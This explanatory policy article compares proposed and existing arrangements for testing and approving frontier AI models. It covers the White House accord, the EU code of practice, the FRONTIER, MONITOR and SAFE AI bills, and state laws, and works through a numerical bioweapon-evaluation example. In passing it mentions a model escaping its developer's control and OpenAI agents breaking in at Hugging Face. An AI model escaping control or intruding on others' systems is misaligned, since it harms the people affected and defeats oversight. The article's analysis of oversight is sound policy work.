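In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by December 31 and set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by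 the end of January to review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The European Union hurriedly changed its draft AI Act in 2023 to cover systems like ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A code of practice followed in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Developers who sign agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer picks the evaluator and decides whether to release the model.

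*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress that would take the final decision away from the company. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test them.

In 2023, OpenAI called for powerful models to be licensed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both this bill and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations. An earlier version of Trahan's bill would have had the government license these organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

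The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could catch a dangerous model that the company never meant to sell. The government would set the safety standards. It could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human supervision of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed.

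The Federation of American Scientists has a more modest plan for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models. These centres already work for the Defense Department, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about which models the order covers.

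| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | Who decides on release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Developer, with an outside auditor | Developer | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by December 31 |
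| EU code of practice | Developer and outside evaluators | Developer, though the European Commission can demand a recall | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government | Bill introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Discussion draft of December 2 |
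| Research centres | Federally funded research centres | Developer | Proposal of October 2026 |

### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a set of 100 tasks measures how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. There is good evidence that a model that can complete at least 50 of them needs stronger filters before release. With the best prompts and tools, a new model has a 54% chance of completing each task, so it is slightly above that threshold.

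If the developer reviews the model alone, its own staff run the tests. They know how to get the best performance from the model, which completes 54 tasks on average. But the company sets its own threshold at 55. The testing takes three weeks, and then the chief executive decides. Luck typically moves the score by about 5 points in either direction, so the model reaches 55 only 46% of the time. More often than not, the company releases it without the filters.

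Now suppose a shared body does everything. It uses the correct threshold of 50 but gets the model only after training ends. It needs two weeks to arrange access and three to run the tests. Its testers don't know which tools the model works best with, so the model completes only 46 tasks on average. It reaches 50 just 24% of the time, so the shared body usually clears a model that should have had filters.

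In the third arrangement, the shared body sets the threshold at 50 and the developer supplies the tests and the inside knowledge. Its staff spend three weeks on the tests and hand over the full records. The shared body spends a fourth week repeating some of the tests, then decides. Under this arrangement, the model gets its filters 82% of the time.

| | Developer alone | Shared body alone | Shared threshold, developer's tests |
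|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive | Shared body | Shared body |
| Threshold | 55 tasks | 50 tasks | 50 tasks |
| Average score | 54 | 46 | 54 |
| Time | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Chance that this model gets filters | 46% | 24% | 82% |
| Chance that a safer model gets filters it doesn't need | 4% | 1% | 24% |

The last row is for a model whose true success rate on the tasks is 46%. The third arrangement restricts it about a quarter of the time, which hurts the company and its customers. Running 400 tasks instead of 100 would cut that rate to 6% and raise the chance of catching the dangerous model to 95%.

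Extra testing would make the other two arrangements less likely to catch the dangerous model. With 400 tasks, the developer working alone would catch it 36% of the time, and the shared body working alone 6%. A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it can't make up for a threshold that is too high or a tester who doesn't know how to use the model.

This example assumes that 50 is the right threshold. If 55 were right, the developer's own rule would be correct, and the third arrangement would put needless filters on this model 82% of the time. The third arrangement also depends on the developer making an honest effort. If company staff got the model to complete only 46 tasks, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of catching the model would fall to 24%, the same as if the shared body had worked alone. The shared body therefore has to watch some of the tests or repeat them with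 the company's best tools.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the current proposals to the third arrangement, because the government would set the standards and its evaluators would work among people who know the model. Illinois will stay close to the first arrangement, even after its audits begin.

### Objections to a shared body

A shared body may leak the secrets of several companies at once. An industry critic quoted by the Washington Examiner in June objected to the federal bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends already have secure facilities. Evaluators who work inside the company also reduce this risk, because the most sensitive material can stay there. But evaluators who share an office with developers for years may start to think like them, so the government would need to rotate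 them.

Review by outsiders also takes time, and the Federation of American Scientists accepts that its own plan would cause some delay. Reviewers could avoid much of it by starting during training instead of waiting for a finished model. A deadline would help too, but the law would have to specify what happens when reviewers miss it. An understaffed agency will end up approving models it hasn't examined if companies can release them once the deadline passes, and it will hold up safe models if companies have to wait.

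State laws could bring back repeated review. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed an earlier federal bill and wanted one with narrower limits on state laws. But if states can add their own requirements, five states could each demand a separate audit of the same safeguards. Only Illinois requires an audit so far. States could avoid this duplication by accepting one another's audits, much as hospitals accept review by another hospital's board under a reliance agreement.

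Political control is harder to deal with. A government that can block a model can use that power to punish one company or help another. The SAFE AI Act would give that power to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the new regulator without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points this out but says it was probably a drafting accident.

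One option is to specify in law when officials may block a model. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that does this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

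Limits like these would make political abuse harder, but they could also prevent officials from blocking the model in the example above. That model makes a weapon somewhat easier for a novice to build, but officials would struggle to show that an attack was imminent. A company that sells models also has an interest in keeping the grounds for blocking them narrow.

However, politics has influenced decisions even though the law leaves out this power. The administration forced Anthropic to disable a model in June 2026, when none of these bills was law. A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials more than the present system does.

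A mistake in a shared standard can also affect every developer, just as one board's mistake can affect every site in a trial. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If companies learned to train equally dangerous models with half that much computing, the Act would not cover those models.

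Letting developers and states be stricter helps when the shared standard is too weak. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take this approach, and one of them calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the shared standard can also be too strict, so the shared body would have to publish the evidence for its thresholds and change them when developers' tests showed they were wrong.

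### Objections to developer review

A developer profits from a release but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. One argument for still leaving release decisions to developers is that lawsuits and fines make carelessness expensive. The SAFE AI Act would add to this pressure by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to pay for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

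The Illinois fines are too small to change much. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading companies earn many times more.

Outside auditors are a better safeguard against self-interest, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have selected. That is too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and doesn't depend on developers' fees, but the criticism is fair for private auditors.

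Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A developer disappointed with its results could still hire a different evaluator the next year, just as a commercial review board's customers can switch boards. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. If the clearinghouse also decided who tested which model, developers couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator.

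The other main objection to the present system is that companies' thresholds are uneven. Its defenders can answer that nobody yet knows where the right thresholds are, so it is useful for companies to try different ones. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments: acting too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is an attempt to get more evidence first.

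This is a good reason to let developers propose thresholds and publish their results, but a poor one for letting each developer apply its own threshold indefinitely. If three companies each use a different threshold on a different model, their results provide little evidence about which threshold is best. A shared body could ask them all to run a common set of tests alongside their own, which would show how far their standards differ before lawmakers had to choose between them.
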